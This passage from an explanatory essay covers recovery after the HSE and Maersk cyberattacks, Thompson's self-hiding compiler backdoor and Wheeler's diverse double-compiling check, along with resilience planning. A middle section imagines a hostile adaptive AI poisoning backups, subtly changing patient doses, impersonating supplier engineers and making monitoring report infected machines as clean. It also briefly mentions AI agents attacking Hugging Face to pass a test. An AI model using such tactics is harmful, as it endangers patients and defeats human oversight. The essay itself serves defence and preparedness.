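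After that, engineers reconnect in stages. Irish hospitals where the attackers had been active went through three "gateways". They started with internal systems and no internet, then allowed specific internet traffic, and finally returned to normal use. The last hospital finished on 10 September.

Reconnecting machines in stages matters because no inspection catches everything. The HSE restored more than 87,000 machines. If one in a thousand had still been infected after inspection, about 87 infected machines would have rejoined the network. If engineers reconnect 1,000 machines at a time, each group would contain about one infected machine, and they can watch the group before joining it to the rest. Watching 87 groups one after another for two days each would take 174 days, so engineers would have to watch many groups at once while keeping them separate.

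Finally, organisations keep watching for the intruder's return. The HSE installed its contractor's monitoring software during the recovery and kept it afterwards. Before the attack, an outside company had monitored the HSE's antivirus alerts only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., with somebody on call at night.

### Restoring a region

When an attack disables a whole region, power has to come back first, then communications, then identity checks, and then payments. Telephone exchanges and mobile masts need electricity, and the servers that check passwords need both electricity and a network. A payment needs all three, because the bank has to receive the request and confirm who is making it. If banks reconnected before replacing stolen administrator accounts, an intruder could use those accounts to move money.

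People can do much of the work ahead of time, on isolated equipment that runs on generators. Let aᵢ be the days needed to prepare service i, and cᵢ the days needed to connect it once the service before it is working. Then service i returns on day

Fᵢ = max(Fᵢ₋₁, aᵢ) + cᵢ

The table uses invented numbers and assumes that each service has its own team.

| Service | Days of preparation | Days to connect | Back on day |
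|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Communications | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Identity checks | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Payments | 5 | 1 | 8 |

If one team did everything in sequence, the region would need 19 days instead of eight. Identity checks are the bottleneck. If their backups were bad and preparing the identity checks took 18 days instead of six, payments would return on day 20, no matter how quickly the power came back.

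Some steps in the restart order depend on later ones. Engineers need to talk to each other to restart a grid, so they depend on private networks until the public ones return. They also have to log in to control systems before the normal identity servers are running, so they need emergency accounts that work locally, with the passwords on paper in a safe. Fuel suppliers may want payment before the banks reopen, so the authorities need to pay cash or promise to pay later. Water companies, however, can restart their pumps as soon as they have power.

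### What an adaptive AI would change

NotPetya did most of its damage within hours and couldn't respond to what Maersk's engineers did. PwC describes the techniques used against the HSE as relatively well known, and says the attack would have been worse if the ransomware had spread by itself, destroyed data on a large scale, or reached medical devices or the cloud system for Covid vaccinations. Human attackers could do any of these things, but an adaptive AI might do them all while changing its plans as people responded.

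An AI could start by attacking the backups. Maersk could use copies from a few days earlier because NotPetya struck as soon as it arrived. The HSE's attackers had been inside its network for 57 days before they struck. An AI that stayed hidden that long could taint every recent backup. It could also make small changes to data, such as patients' doses, which are harder to notice than encrypted files. Keeping some copies for a year or more helps with both problems, but the oldest copies will lack recent work.

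Rebuilding would give the AI new ways in. At the HSE, somebody reconnected at least one suspect machine before the security contractor had cleared it. Staff were allowed to use personal email accounts and devices, and technicians gave software suppliers temporary access by sharing their screens. An AI that could imitate a supplier's engineer might get the same access. At Maersk, it could have tried to pass as one of 10,000 temporary helpers whom the permanent staff had never met. A password agreed in person would be a simple defence against this kind of impersonation.

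An AI might also attack the tools that people use to detect it. The ransomware destroyed the HSE's central antivirus server, so investigators could no longer see which alerts the server had received before the attack. They knew the server was gone, but a server that kept running and reported infected machines as clean would be more dangerous.

### Software that hides its own tampering

Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described an extreme form of this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write software as source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into machine instructions, which are very hard to read. Compilers are programs too, and programmers usually build each new version with the previous one.

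Thompson imagined changing a compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would let him into any account. Anyone who read the login program's source code would find nothing wrong, but they could still find the trick by reading the compiler's source code.

So he added a second trick, which made the compiler recognise when it was compiling a new version of itself and add both tricks to that version. After building this compiler once, Thompson could delete the tricks from its source code. Both programs would then have clean source code, but every new compiler would inherit the tricks from the one that built it. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

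Criminals have used a simpler version of the idea. Induc, a virus that security companies discovered in 2009, altered copies of the Delphi programming system so that programs people built with those copies contained the virus.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler developed an answer, which he called diverse double-compiling. Suppose that engineers suspect a compiler A and have its source code s. They also have an unrelated compiler T. If C(s) is the program that compiler C produces from s, they calculate

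X = T(s), then Y = X(s)

and compare Y with A. X contains different machine instructions from A, because another compiler produced it. But if A is honest, X and A follow the same source code and should do the same job, so both should produce exactly the same result when they compile s. Y should then be identical to A, down to the last bit. If A contains Thompson's tricks, Y won't match, because T had no reason to insert them. This requires that an honest A would reproduce itself exactly from s, so engineers have to remove harmless differences such as the date of each build.

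T can have flaws, and even hidden tricks, as long as none of them affect this test. An AI that had spent months in a company's network might have altered every compiler it found there, so the safest choice for T would be an old compiler from a disc that had never been in a networked machine. The test shows that a program matches its source code, but not that the source code is harmless, and a corrupted processor could tamper with the output of both compilers.

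A hospital can't do this in the middle of an emergency, but its software suppliers can do something similar in advance by having several organisations build the same program on separate equipment and publish a digital fingerprint of the result. The hospital then only has to check that its copy has the same fingerprint, using a computer that has never been on the infected network. Engineers can check a suspect disk in a similar way, with scanners from two unrelated companies. A second scanner that uses the same database of known malware would add little, because it would probably miss the same things as the first.

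### Preparations that work against any cause

Most measures that would have helped Maersk and the HSE would help just as much whether an AI, a criminal or a faulty update caused the damage. Jackson considers this a major advantage of resilience, because people can use most such measures before they know the cause.

Some of these measures cost very little. The HSE had no offline copies of its network diagrams, no central list of staff contact details and no complete list of which applications to restore first. It had never set up and tested another way for staff to communicate if email failed. Responders spent the early weeks finding out which programs the health service used and, in some cases, what they were for. An up-to-date printed folder of this information would have saved much of that time.

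An organisation can also measure how long a rebuild would take by practising on a few servers:

days to rebuild = servers × hours per server / (teams × hours worked per day)

Restoring 4,000 servers at two hours each would take 20 teams 40 days, working ten hours a day. If the organisation can manage on paper for only two weeks, it needs more teams, a faster method, or a short list of servers to restore first. A drill might also reveal, before an attack, that the backup of the domain controllers is missing.

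Jackson recommends that infrastructure operators keep alternative communications and manual controls, even though these are less efficient and cost money to maintain. He wants data centres to be able to stop one customer's AI without cutting off other customers. He also says local governments should check in advance whether they have the legal power to disconnect a data centre, and whether their emergency radios would work if an AI-managed system failed. For individuals, he suggests keeping some money in an account that no AI agent can reach, and being ready to manage for a few days without outside help.

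Gruetzemacher thinks preparation might even deter a hostile AI, because the AI would be less certain of winning. That would work only on an AI that plans far ahead and weighs its chances. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, so a country's ability to restart its power grid would have had little effect on what they did.

Organisations often neglect these preparations even when they know about the danger. Jackson notes that a company may see little point in protecting itself if an attack can still reach it through a careless partner. The HSE had this problem because it could not compel the independently run hospitals on its network to keep the improved monitoring after the attack. An internal audit in 2019 also found that it had no standard approach to backups across its own data centres, and it had put the probability of a serious cyber incident at 75% in its risk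 register. When the attack came, about 15 people worked on cybersecurity for a service with more than 130,000 staff, and two of them were students. The €657 million it later planned to spend comes to about €94 million a year, or roughly 0.4% of its 2021 budget.
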